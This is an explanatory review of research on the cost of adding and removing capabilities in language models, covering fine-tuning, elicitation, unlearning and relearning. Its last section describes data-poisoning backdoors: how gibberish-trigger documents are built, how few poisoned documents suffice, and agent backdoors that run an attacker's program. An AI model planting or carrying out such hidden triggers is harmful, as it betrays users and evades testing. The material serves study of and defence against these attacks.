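# The cost of installing and the cost of removing capabilities and behaviours in language models

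## What is being compared, and in what units

A handful of examples is often enough to change the behaviour of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. But when developers train a model to lose a skill or habit, a similarly small amount of further training often brings it back.

Together, the two observations suggest that capabilities and behaviours are easy to add to a model and hard to remove. This is sometimes true, but it can mean several different things, depending on which measures of difficulty are compared and how thorough the removal must be.

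### How training changes a model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, the model starts with random weights and learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a much smaller and more deliberately chosen set of examples.

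Both use gradient steps. In each step, the training software runs a batch of examples through the model, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves each one slightly that way. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a shortcut that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, less than 1% of the total (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*). In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts without worked answers to copy, a scoring procedure rewards or penalises each attempt, and the weights shift to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely.

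### Three distinctions

A capability is something a model can do, under some prompt or after a little training, even if it normally doesn't. A behaviour is what the model tends to do in a given context. Someone who can swear in Italian but never does so at work has the capability but not the behaviour. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) makes much the same distinction between the tasks a model can complete and its "propensities", the behaviours it may show while completing them.

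The first definition is imprecise because "after a little training" doesn't specify how much training is allowed. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Elicitation Game* that people have elicited latent capabilities from models, sometimes long after release. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts as a capability anything a well-resourced outsider could extract by fine-tuning. By that standard, a model already has a skill that takes a thousand training examples to surface, and its ordinary answers are weak evidence of whether it has that skill.

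Installation is training that gives a model something it did not show before. Elicitation uses light training or just a prompt to bring out what the model had already largely learned. A Londoner who speaks only English needs years to learn Portuguese, while a Brazilian who is speaking English can switch to it when asked. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) observes that a latent capability and an absent one can produce the same initial test score. *Bits That Count*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. Showing that a few examples installed a skill therefore requires evidence, beyond the starting score, that the skill was missing.

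The last pair is suppression and removal. Suppression keeps material from appearing in ordinary use but leaves it in the model, where it can be recovered. Removal takes it out of the model. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sorted unlearning methods by which of the two they aim for, and concluded that the methods meant to remove mostly seem to suppress, because the material comes back under adversarial prompts or after fine-tuning on harmless data. They add that suppression may be enough for many commercial deployments.

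Nobody can confirm removal by looking through a neural network's contents, so the usual test is to try teaching the model the material again. A target counts as removed if relearning it takes as much training as it would for a model that never had it. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) treats the delay in relearning as a measure of unlearning in its own right.

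### Four costs, and two meanings of "asymmetry"

That gives four costs to keep apart:

- First learning: the training that a model with random weights needs to reach a stated level.
- Installation: the training that a pretrained model without the target needs to reach the same level.
- Removal: the training needed to take the target out while the rest of the model keeps working.
- Relearning: the training needed after that to bring the target back to the stated level.

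The first two can differ greatly. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small chess models without the training signal for one skill (replying to check), then supplied it. They express the cost as the number of tokens needed to reach a fixed level, divided by the number a model of the same size needs from random weights. For the most advanced checkpoint of each training run, this fraction was at most 0.10 to 0.78%.

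People who call installing and removing asymmetric may be comparing installation with removal, or removal with relearning. An invented example shows that these two comparisons can give very different results. All figures are numbers of training examples.

| Invented target | Installation | Removal | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A difficult skill | 20,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| A simple habit | 50 | 1,000 | 50 |

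Removing the skill looks easy compared with installing it, which takes twenty times the resources, but hard compared with restoring it afterwards, which takes a twentieth of the resources. Removing the habit takes more resources than either installing or restoring it.

Relearning takes 50 examples in both rows, but it leads to opposite conclusions about whether the removal worked. A model that never had the skill would need 20,000 examples, so one that needs only 50 kept most of the skill, and the "removal" was suppression. A model that never had the habit would also need 50, so by the test above the habit is gone. It returns quickly because habits of that kind take few examples to teach to any model. Fast relearning therefore does not by itself prove that a removal failed; it has to be faster than learning in a model that never had the skill or habit.

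### Why published figures rarely line up

A developer who fine-tunes on 1,000 examples of 200 tokens each, in batches of 20, for three epochs (passes through the data) trains for 150 steps on 600,000 tokens. A paper may give the size of this run in examples, epochs, steps or tokens, and the ratios between these units vary from run to run. Marosi and Antal found, for runs of at least 25 steps, that cutting the batch to a quarter of its size raised the tokens needed by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.65 but the steps by a factor of 4.3 to 6.6. An attack that takes ten steps and a removal that takes a thousand may therefore differ by more or less than a factor of 100 in tokens.

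Training steps also differ in how much text they process. Removal training usually has to lower performance on a forget set (the material to be removed) while preserving performance on a retain set (samples of everything else). According to *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025), many methods use about as much retain data as forget data. One step of such a method therefore processes roughly twice as much text as the forget data alone.

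Other papers report only wall-clock time. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) gives 701 seconds for retraining an image classifier from scratch, about 60 for its own unlearning method and under 8 for the fastest alternative. The tests shared a processor with unrelated jobs, so the figures are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

The result also depends on which training steps are counted. The 0.10 to 0.78% in the chess experiment leaves out 50 preparatory steps, which restore the internal state of the training software and contain none of the withheld material. Including them raises the figure to 3.1 to 7.5%. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how much of the withheld material the model needs, which matters if that material is scarce. The second is closer to what the whole operation takes.

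Nearly all published counts are upper bounds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite a well-known result that 1,000 examples suffice to make a pretrained model follow instructions, but this does not show that 300 would have failed. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap, and it labels this count an upper bound on the minimum. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure adaptation by task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score. No procedure can compute that minimum length, even in principle, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper bound on it.

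Measured removal costs are also upper bounds, set by the methods tried so far. The ratio of two upper bounds is very weak evidence about the ratio of the true minimums, since a better method for either installation or removal would change it. An attack that restores a skill in 50 steps shows that relearning takes at most 50 steps, but an attack that fails after 5,000 steps doesn't establish a lower bound, because another learning rate or dataset might have succeeded in 20.

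The performance threshold matters as much as the unit. Closing half of a performance gap is much easier than closing all of it, so a paper that counts a skill as recovered when half the lost accuracy returns will report a lower relearning cost than one that requires all of it, even from the same training run. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the whole trade-off between score and program length, without naming any single pair of values that would count as "superficial" adaptation.

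Finally, a removal cost is close to meaningless without a figure for what else the removal broke. Overwriting every weight with random numbers removes any capability without any training, but it also destroys the rest of the model, and some unlearning runs come close to this. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning facts about invented authors, found that models produced gibberish after two epochs of unlearning. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that a higher learning rate, which makes each step larger, generally lowers accuracy on the forget set but also wrecks the model's usefulness.

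Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, blend the weights from before and after unlearning until performance on other material returns to a common level, and only then compare how much of the target remains. This can settle rankings that the raw scores leave open. In their illustration, plain gradient ascent (ordinary training run in reverse, so that error on the forget set goes up) is better at removal and a gentler variant is better at retention, but the gentler variant comes out ahead overall once retention is equal. Even the best-ranked method may still be inadequate. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested six methods and found none that combined thorough forgetting, resistance to recovery and a working model. One kept 99.2% of the model's usefulness but largely failed to remove the target.

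### The model that never saw the data

Having a fixed point of comparison eases most of these problems. The standard choice is a reference model trained the same way but without the target data. It serves as the goal for removal and as the baseline for interpreting relearning times.

A model that never saw the forget set may still answer some of its questions, because the same facts appear elsewhere in its training data or follow from things it did see. In that case, driving the score to zero removes too much. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measured this on the TOFU task by comparing the output probabilities of unlearned models with those of a retrained one. Methods that make the unwanted answers less likely ended up at a distance of 0.7 to 1.2 from the retrained model, while methods that try to restore the earlier distribution stayed at about 0.1.

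The amount a model recovers during relearning is hard to interpret without a reference model that never had the capability. The model may relearn more easily than the reference, less easily, or about as easily. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on German, switched them to another language in imitation of children adopted abroad, and later taught them German again. They reached 70% accuracy in 12.8% fewer steps than controls whose first language had been English, so a small but real trace of German remained. *UNO* (2025) ran a similar comparison on image generators after unlearning. Every unlearned model recovered the forgotten attribute more readily than the retrained reference on celebrity faces, but on handwritten digits every one recovered less than the reference, which made them harder to teach than a model that had never known the digit.

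A training run for a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so nobody retrains one to check a single deletion. A common class of unlearning methods may also be unable to match the retrained model. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same model on the same four datasets in different orders, then used the same procedure to unlearn one of the datasets from each copy. The copies diverged within a few steps. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of the targeted responses by between 5.3 and 7.9 when that dataset had come earlier in the sequence, and by under 0.2 when it had come last. For a simplified linear model and methods that use only the forget set, they prove that the gap between two such copies grows exponentially with the number of unlearning steps, so the two cannot both stay close to the same retrained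 model. The measurements mean that the cost of removal depends on the training history as well as on the model and the target.

In 2026 two groups argued that much of the confusion starts with the word "unlearning". *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals, each with its own reference model. Untraining reverses the effect of particular examples, as when a user asks a company to delete her data, and the reference is a model trained without those examples. Unlearning, as the paper defines it, removes the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent, such as dangerous knowledge, and the reference is a model trained without any instance of it. The two goals can require very different amounts of change to the model. If a forget set holds three unremarkable documents on a subject that thousands of others cover,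 untraining them requires almost no change, while unlearning the subject requires a great deal.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would also split the term, but they would reserve "machine unlearning" for what Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining, which is the deletion of a precisely specified dataset, judged against retraining without it. They would use other names for everything else, including suppressing outputs, scrambling internal representations, editing facts, training refusals and filtering at the time of use. Their best example is a model trained without permission on another company's mathematical reasoning. If the test of unlearning is whether the model still answers those particular problems, it can pass by refusing them while keeping all the general mathematical skill it gained. To the objection that retraining is too expensive, they reply that a stated proxy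 is enough, such as a smaller retrained model or a checkpoint saved before the disputed data was added.

Which of the two meanings is called "unlearning" matters less than stating which reference a cost is measured against. Most papers still use the word for any later training meant to make a model lose something. Some targets have no reference under either proposal. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection in image models, which may depend on so many different training examples that there is no natural set to leave out. The strict test for removal cannot be applied when no one can say what a model never trained on the target would look like.

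## How little it takes to bring out a skill the model nearly has

Most of the evidence that a few examples can change a model comes from conversation and mathematics. Pretraining data includes a lot of both, so it is hard to tell whether a small training set installed a skill or only elicited it.

### A thousand worked answers

The figure of 1,000 examples comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 750 questions and answers from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, plus 250 that they wrote or adapted themselves. The set totals about 750,000 tokens. They kept a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth pass through it, or roughly 160 to 310 steps at 32 examples a batch. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of GPT-4, the leading model of the time, and judged the fine-tuned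 model's answers as good or better in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a copy trained on 52,000 examples.

Some behaviours needed far fewer than a thousand examples. Only 13 of the training examples showed a full or partial refusal, yet the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Adding 30 sample dialogues greatly improved its handling of longer conversations.

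Zhou and colleagues explained this with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small training set should be enough, even if it isn't especially refined. In *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), training on only the 1,000 longest of those 52,000 examples gave better instruction-following than training on all of them, though not as good as the hand-picked thousand.

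Chat is an easy skill to bring out, because tone and layout count for so much. Two papers tried the same approach on competition mathematics, both starting with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model made by Alibaba. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained it on 1,000 problems with worked solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. Out of 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics examination, the number it solved rose from 8 (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%). Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, so that it continued, raised the number to 17. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 817 examples and raised the score on the same examination from 16.5% to 57.1%.

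The untrained model's scores in the two papers differ by ten points. Muennighoff and colleagues took one answer per problem, always choosing the most likely next token, while Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 random attempts. Ten points is three problems on a 30-problem test, so only large differences mean much.

Extra data of the same kind added little. Muennighoff and colleagues got no substantial gain over their chosen thousand examples by training on the whole pool of 59,000, though a thousand picked at random from the pool did much worse. Ye and colleagues found that training on 100,000 examples from a public collection cut the model's average over ten tests from 49.9% to 32.3%. A thousand examples did not give the best achievable score, however. A model trained on 800,000 solutions by DeepSeek's R1, a much stronger reasoner, scored 72.6% on AIME.

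Neither count includes the work of finding the examples. Ye and colleagues started from tens of millions of problems, used several strong models to discard the easy ones, and then collected solutions from human experts, R1 and other models. The finished set has only 817 examples, but anyone starting without it would have to do this search as well.

### One problem and two million attempts

Reinforcement learning can work with even less material. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem, rewarding each attempt that ended in the listed answer. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same result as training on 1,209 problems.

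The "one example" is a single problem that the model attempted about two million times in the longest runs, which lasted 2,000 steps with 1,024 attempts per step. The paper counts eight weight updates as one step, so those runs made about 16,000 updates. Wang and colleagues say that the method saves no computation and may need more.

The model also had little to learn from the problem itself. One of the most effective problems was to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Before training on it, the model could usually complete every step except the final cube root, and 57.8% of its attempts ended in 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. The answer key gives 12.8, so the training rewarded a slightly wrong answer, yet the model still improved at mathematics.

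Other treatments of the same model help to explain why:

| Treatment of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| The sail problem, with a solution, placed in the prompt | 59.0% |
| 20 steps of training that only encourages varied output | 63.4% |
| The sail problem, with a reward for any answer in the right format | 65.4% |
| The sail problem, with a reward for the listed answer | 72.8% |
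| 1,209 problems, with a reward for the listed answers | 73.6% |

Rewarding the format alone produced four-fifths of the gain from the sail problem. The untrained model repeated itself at the end of up to 40% of its MATH500 responses and sometimes never gave a final answer. Fixing this looks like a large improvement in mathematics if only the score is measured. The remaining seven points depended on rewarding the answer too. For the 7-billion-parameter version, putting the solved problem in the prompt raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4% without training, compared with 79.2% after training.

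On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the same problem added only five points and the full set of 1,209 problems added even less, so the model evidently didn't lack data. A problem too hard for Qwen to solve also helped much less, because failed attempts receive no reward. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) found that one well-chosen maths problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem designed to combine several subjects improved them more.

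### Thirteen numbers

The size of the change to the weights gives a more direct limit on what training can have added. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, set out to make that change as small as possible. Ordinary low-rank adaptation of an 8-billion-parameter model trains at least 3 million numbers. Their version first splits each weight matrix W into its strongest directions (a standard decomposition, written UΣVᵀ), and then changes it by

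W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The matrices P are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the numbers v. Many layers can share the same few numbers. Changing one number shifts many parts of the network at once, along directions that were already prominent in it.

Reinforcement learning that trained only 13 parameters, 26 bytes in all, brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives two baselines. Its text puts the model at 76% before this training, but its results table gives 88.2% and lists 76.0% for a smaller model. The gain is therefore either 15 points or about 3.

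Harder tests give stronger evidence that a small change can bring out a skill. Training only 13 parameters raised the average score on six sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K, from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%, so training 13 achieved about two-thirds of that gain.

Training the model to imitate worked solutions was much less efficient, reaching 83% on GSM8K with the same 13 numbers. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has to learn under each method. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, which is whether the attempt succeeded. A written solution also contains a lot of incidental wording, which supervised training teaches the model to reproduce along with the mathematics.

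As with the single problem, the small update still took a lot of training. The GSM8K runs went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, or 90,000 attempts. Everything the model learned from them had to fit in 208 bits, about as much as 26 characters of plain text, which is too little to hold a course in arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and only the style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers.

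It is less clear what the weights already contained. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. If so, the small updates may bring out memorised problems as well as a general ability to reason. The experiments cover only mathematics, and the smallest updates helped only the larger models.

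### Counting everything in bits

A thousand examples, 13 parameters and one solved problem in a prompt are all small amounts, but they are measured in different units. Task complexity, a measure from Vergara-Browne and colleagues based on program length, lets us compare them on one scale.

A task T has four parts: a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability for each input, and a scoring rule S. For grade-school mathematics the inputs are word problems, the outputs are strings of text, and S gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The score of a program P is its average over inputs x drawn with those probabilities:

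score(P) = E[S(x, P(x))]

In symbols, the complexity of the task at a target score δ is:

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A program that answers 90% of word problems with no outside help would have to contain a good deal of English and arithmetic, so this number is presumably enormous. Now let the program use a model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length. The shortest program that reaches δ with their help has length C(T_δ | θ), and the saving is the information the model contains about the task:

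I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

In these terms the superficial alignment hypothesis says that for many tasks of practical interest C(T_δ) is large and C(T_δ | θ) is small.

Each kind of adaptation is measured by writing it as a Python script with a file attached and counting the bits in both. Standard software libraries are not included in the count.

- For training data, the file holds the examples in compressed form. The model itself does the compressing, so text that it predicts well takes few bits. The script unpacks a batch, trains on it and goes on to the next.
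- For an adapter, the file holds the trained numbers, usually at 16 bits each.
- For a prompt, the file holds the compressed prompt, which the script unpacks and places before every question.

Prompts scored best among the shortest programs, small sets of training data did best at medium lengths, and adapters did best among the longest. By this count the 13 parameters would take up 208 bits, and the script that installs them would make up nearly all of the program.

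A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) brings Olmo3-32B, a model with public weights and training data, to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without adaptation, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A 151-kilobyte program brings Olmo3-32B to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improve on that.

The 4,358 bits have room for about 9 to 20 average examples from the full maths dataset. Most of the bits are script, since the scripts for prompts and small training sets take between 2,832 and 3,704 bits, which leaves 654 to 1,526 bits for content. The full dataset has 395,000 examples and compresses to about 30 million bits, or 76 bits each. The real number of examples is probably lower, because the dataset expands 7,500 original problems more than fiftyfold and near-copies compress well, so a fresh problem should take more than 76 bits.

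Reaching a model's best score can take far more. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed 5 million bits (about 600 kilobytes) on GSM8K and 25 million (3 megabytes) on an instruction-following test. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, didn't level off on GSM8K until 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes.

That last figure is almost certainly far above the true minimum. It is about the size of the whole model because the program contains a complete set of fine-tuned weights. But those weights came from training on the maths dataset, which compresses to under 4 megabytes. A program that contained the dataset instead and repeated the training should do the same job in less than a thousandth of the space.

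Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that developers apply before release, greatly reduces the amount of information needed to bring out a skill. In the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3-7B, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made almost no difference to the score. This may be partly because both developers had included training material for these tests. The result still suggests that a short prompt to a released model can do what took megabytes of adaptation before post-training.

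Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose the same measure for deciding whether to release a model's weights. If I(T_δ; θ) is low for a dangerous task, having the weights makes the task little easier. Using the measure would require an estimate of C(T_δ), the length of the best program without any model, which they concede is hard to get. Everyone can agree that this length is large for mathematics, but it may be exactly what people disagree about for a particular hazardous skill.

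### Where a few examples are not enough

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction-following and questions that need several steps. They looked for the point at which more examples stop helping, and mostly did not find one. Scores rose in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b depends on the model and task. If b were 4, for instance, doubling the score would take sixteen times as many examples. On such a curve, each further point takes more examples than the last, but adding examples always raises the score.

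They then sorted the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors had largely levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to its full size.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on the original evidence from 2023, which was mainly preference ratings. They trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on the thousand chat examples of Zhou and colleagues and another on a thousand maths problems. The chat copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to those problems, it preferred the chat copy's 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24%, even though the maths copy had solved about three times as many.

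Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis never required scores to level off early, and that their definition allows for continued improvement by including the target score δ. It can take little to bring a model to 72% and a great deal to bring it to 95%. This preserves the hypothesis but makes it more modest, since it now holds only up to a stated score.

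Slow improvement does not show that the model lacked the skill, either. In the 13-parameter runs, imitating worked solutions was an inefficient way to bring out mathematical ability, and all of Raghavendra and colleagues' training runs used imitation. Some of those thousands of examples may have been needed only because the method of elicitation was poor.

Facts are a cleaner case, because a model cannot have learned about an event before it happened. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's training data ends. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and a two-step question that uses the answer, such as who that artist's father is. They tested the pretrained model and a copy with extra training on multi-step questions. The extra training included no news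 from after the cutoff.

| How the model received the events | Pretrained: direct | Pretrained: two-step | Reasoning-trained: direct | Reasoning-trained: two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| Three passes over the text of the events | 35% | 16% | 34% | 39% |
| Fine-tuning on the direct question, the event and its answer | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| The event placed in the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

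The direct scores after fine-tuning are inflated because the model had trained on those same questions. The two-step scores are a fairer measure. Training the pretrained model three times on a plain report raised its two-step score only from 12% to 16%, so it could barely use the information. Presenting the event as a question and answer worked much better. For the reasoning-trained copy, putting the event in the prompt worked better than any form of training.

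About 2,700 practice questions had also made that copy better at using whatever new information it received, though the questions supplied none themselves. So some of the training that seems necessary to teach a model a fact is instead needed to get the model to apply it.

The facts also show why a low bit count alone cannot distinguish elicitation from installation. A singer's name takes only a few dozen bits to write down, so a program containing a hundred such facts would also be short. But the program would have to contain all of them, because none of them are already in the model. Nine maths problems, by contrast, do not contain the arithmetic and English needed to solve thousands of others. Elicitation is the better explanation only when training supplies much less information than the skill contains.

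### Testing the elicitation claim

Many researchers now consider the point settled. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), for example, treats the success of training on 1,000 examples as revealing a reasoning ability already latent in the pretrained weights. But the claim can't be proved false if any gain from ten examples counts as elicitation and any gain from ten thousand counts as inefficient elicitation.

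The same examples should do much less for a model with poorer pretraining. Ye and colleagues tested this by training an older Qwen model, with the same architecture and number of parameters, on their 817 examples. It reached 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model, and 60.4% on MATH500, compared with 94.8%. The newer model was pretrained on better data, particularly in mathematics and code. The two also differ in other ways, including their later chat training, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the mathematics data. It does show that the 817 examples are not enough by themselves to give the skill to every model of that size. None of the methods Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried got a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B above 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% after pretraining.

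If the examples mainly show the model how to approach a problem, errors in them should also do little harm. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in Muennighoff and colleagues' training set correct. When Wang and colleagues replaced 60% of the answers to their 1,209 problems with random wrong ones, the model's score on MATH500 fell only from 73.6% to 71.8%. With 90% of the answers wrong, it still scored 67.8%, far above the 36.0% it scored before this training.

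A third check is to give the untrained model many attempts at each problem. If it sometimes succeeds, training may only have made success more frequent. Wang and colleagues cite research in which untrained models, given enough attempts, solved a wider range of problems than the same models after reinforcement learning. This supports the view that reinforcement learning elicits skills the model already has. It is weaker evidence about the thousand-example results, where the solutions came largely from stronger models and could have included methods the student had never used. If the trained student solved problems that its untrained version failed after thousands of attempts, that would be good evidence that training had installed a skill.

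The clearest evidence against the claim would be a model that gained, with little training, a skill it demonstrably lacked. The chess experiment by Marosi and Antal comes close, because its models lacked the skill of replying to check but had almost everything it depends on, and they learned it with little training. This may also partly explain the small numbers for mathematics, in which case "elicitation" is too strong a word for them.

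A hidden trigger is a stronger counterexample. No pretrained model gives a special response to a phrase that an attacker has just made up, so the model has to learn the link between the phrase and the response in training. This also takes little training, but here the reason is that there is so little to learn.

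## Hidden triggers: the cost of planting one and of training it away

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. The trigger might be a nonsense word, a tag at the top of the prompt or a certain kind of file name. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data with documents that link the trigger to the behaviour.

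The simplest hidden trigger makes a model produce gibberish. Anthropic has described the documents its researchers and their collaborators wrote to plant one. Each starts with up to 1,000 characters of real text, followed by a made-up keyword and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the model's vocabulary. Because random tokens are unpredictable, the model minimizes its error after the keyword by spreading its probability thinly over the whole vocabulary. Doing that anywhere else would greatly increase its error. The keyword is the only sign that random tokens will follow, and clean documents rarely contain it, so training on them does little to break the link between the keyword and gibberish.

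### A fixed number of documents

Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so poisoning them would require more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models from random weights. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens, with 100, 250 or 500 gibberish documents mixed into the training data.

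They measured success by how much the keyword increased perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among at each point in a text. An increase of 50 means visibly broken output. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 by the end of training for models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens, whereas a 0.1% share would have been about 155,000 documents of the same length.

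The amount of clean text made little difference. Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on twice the usual amount, and the keyword started to work after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. Runs with 100 documents failed, so this is one of the few triggers for which experiments have found both a number that works and a number that doesn't. For this keyword and this kind of document, the minimum is probably between 100 and 250, though a better-designed document might need fewer copies.

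They also tested a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published intermediate checkpoint and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. But when each batch contained many of them, the model needed more in total, perhaps because it needs a certain number of successive updates however many examples each one contains. When every example in the batch was poisoned, the trigger took hold after four batches of 1,024, which is very few training steps but a fairly large number of poisoned examples (about 4,100).

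Planting a trigger during fine-tuning took fewer examples still. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the trigger worked more than 80% of the time, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered far more than the amount of clean data. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

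The backdoors were also hard to notice. Poisoning Pythia changed its scores on eight standard tests by at most one percentage point.

### When the hidden behaviour is harder

The figure of 250 documents applies to a very simple, low-stakes behaviour. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The 72 models also did not go through the chat training that a developer would apply before release.

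In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to a real attack. They wanted an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer, to download and run an attacker's program whenever the trigger appeared. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or about 500,000 short documents, was poison. Then they turned each model into an agent with clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

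An attack counted as successful if at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt produced the malicious command. When the trigger was a kind of file path that could appear in the user's own request, the largest model produced the command on 92.0% of prompts after fine-tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. When the trigger was a rare string embedded in other text, the final figure was 10.5%.

Cutting the rare-string poison to 2,500 documents lowered the success rate to 1.4% in a single run. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, but theirs were longer, so the two sets of poison were about the same size, at roughly 500,000 tokens here and 420,000 in their study. About as much text as reliably made a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish therefore almost never got a smaller model to run a command. The comparison is rough, because the training and the measures of success also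 differed, but it is a good reason not to cite 250 documents as the number needed for backdoors in general.

The larger figure isn't settled either. When the documents were written differently, the same 0.1% share of poison achieved only 3.2% success on the file-path trigger instead of 92.7%, so improving the writing further might lower that larger figure a good deal. Success on that trigger also rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest with the same share of poison.

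### Wearing it away with clean data

Further training on clean text weakens a backdoor, but slowly. After Souly and colleagues planted the German trigger in Pythia with five poisoned batches, its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of the clean training lowered it by about the same amount. How long a backdoor lasted also depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the batches, even when the trigger worked almost perfectly at the start. In the fine-tuned Llama model, 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close to zero.

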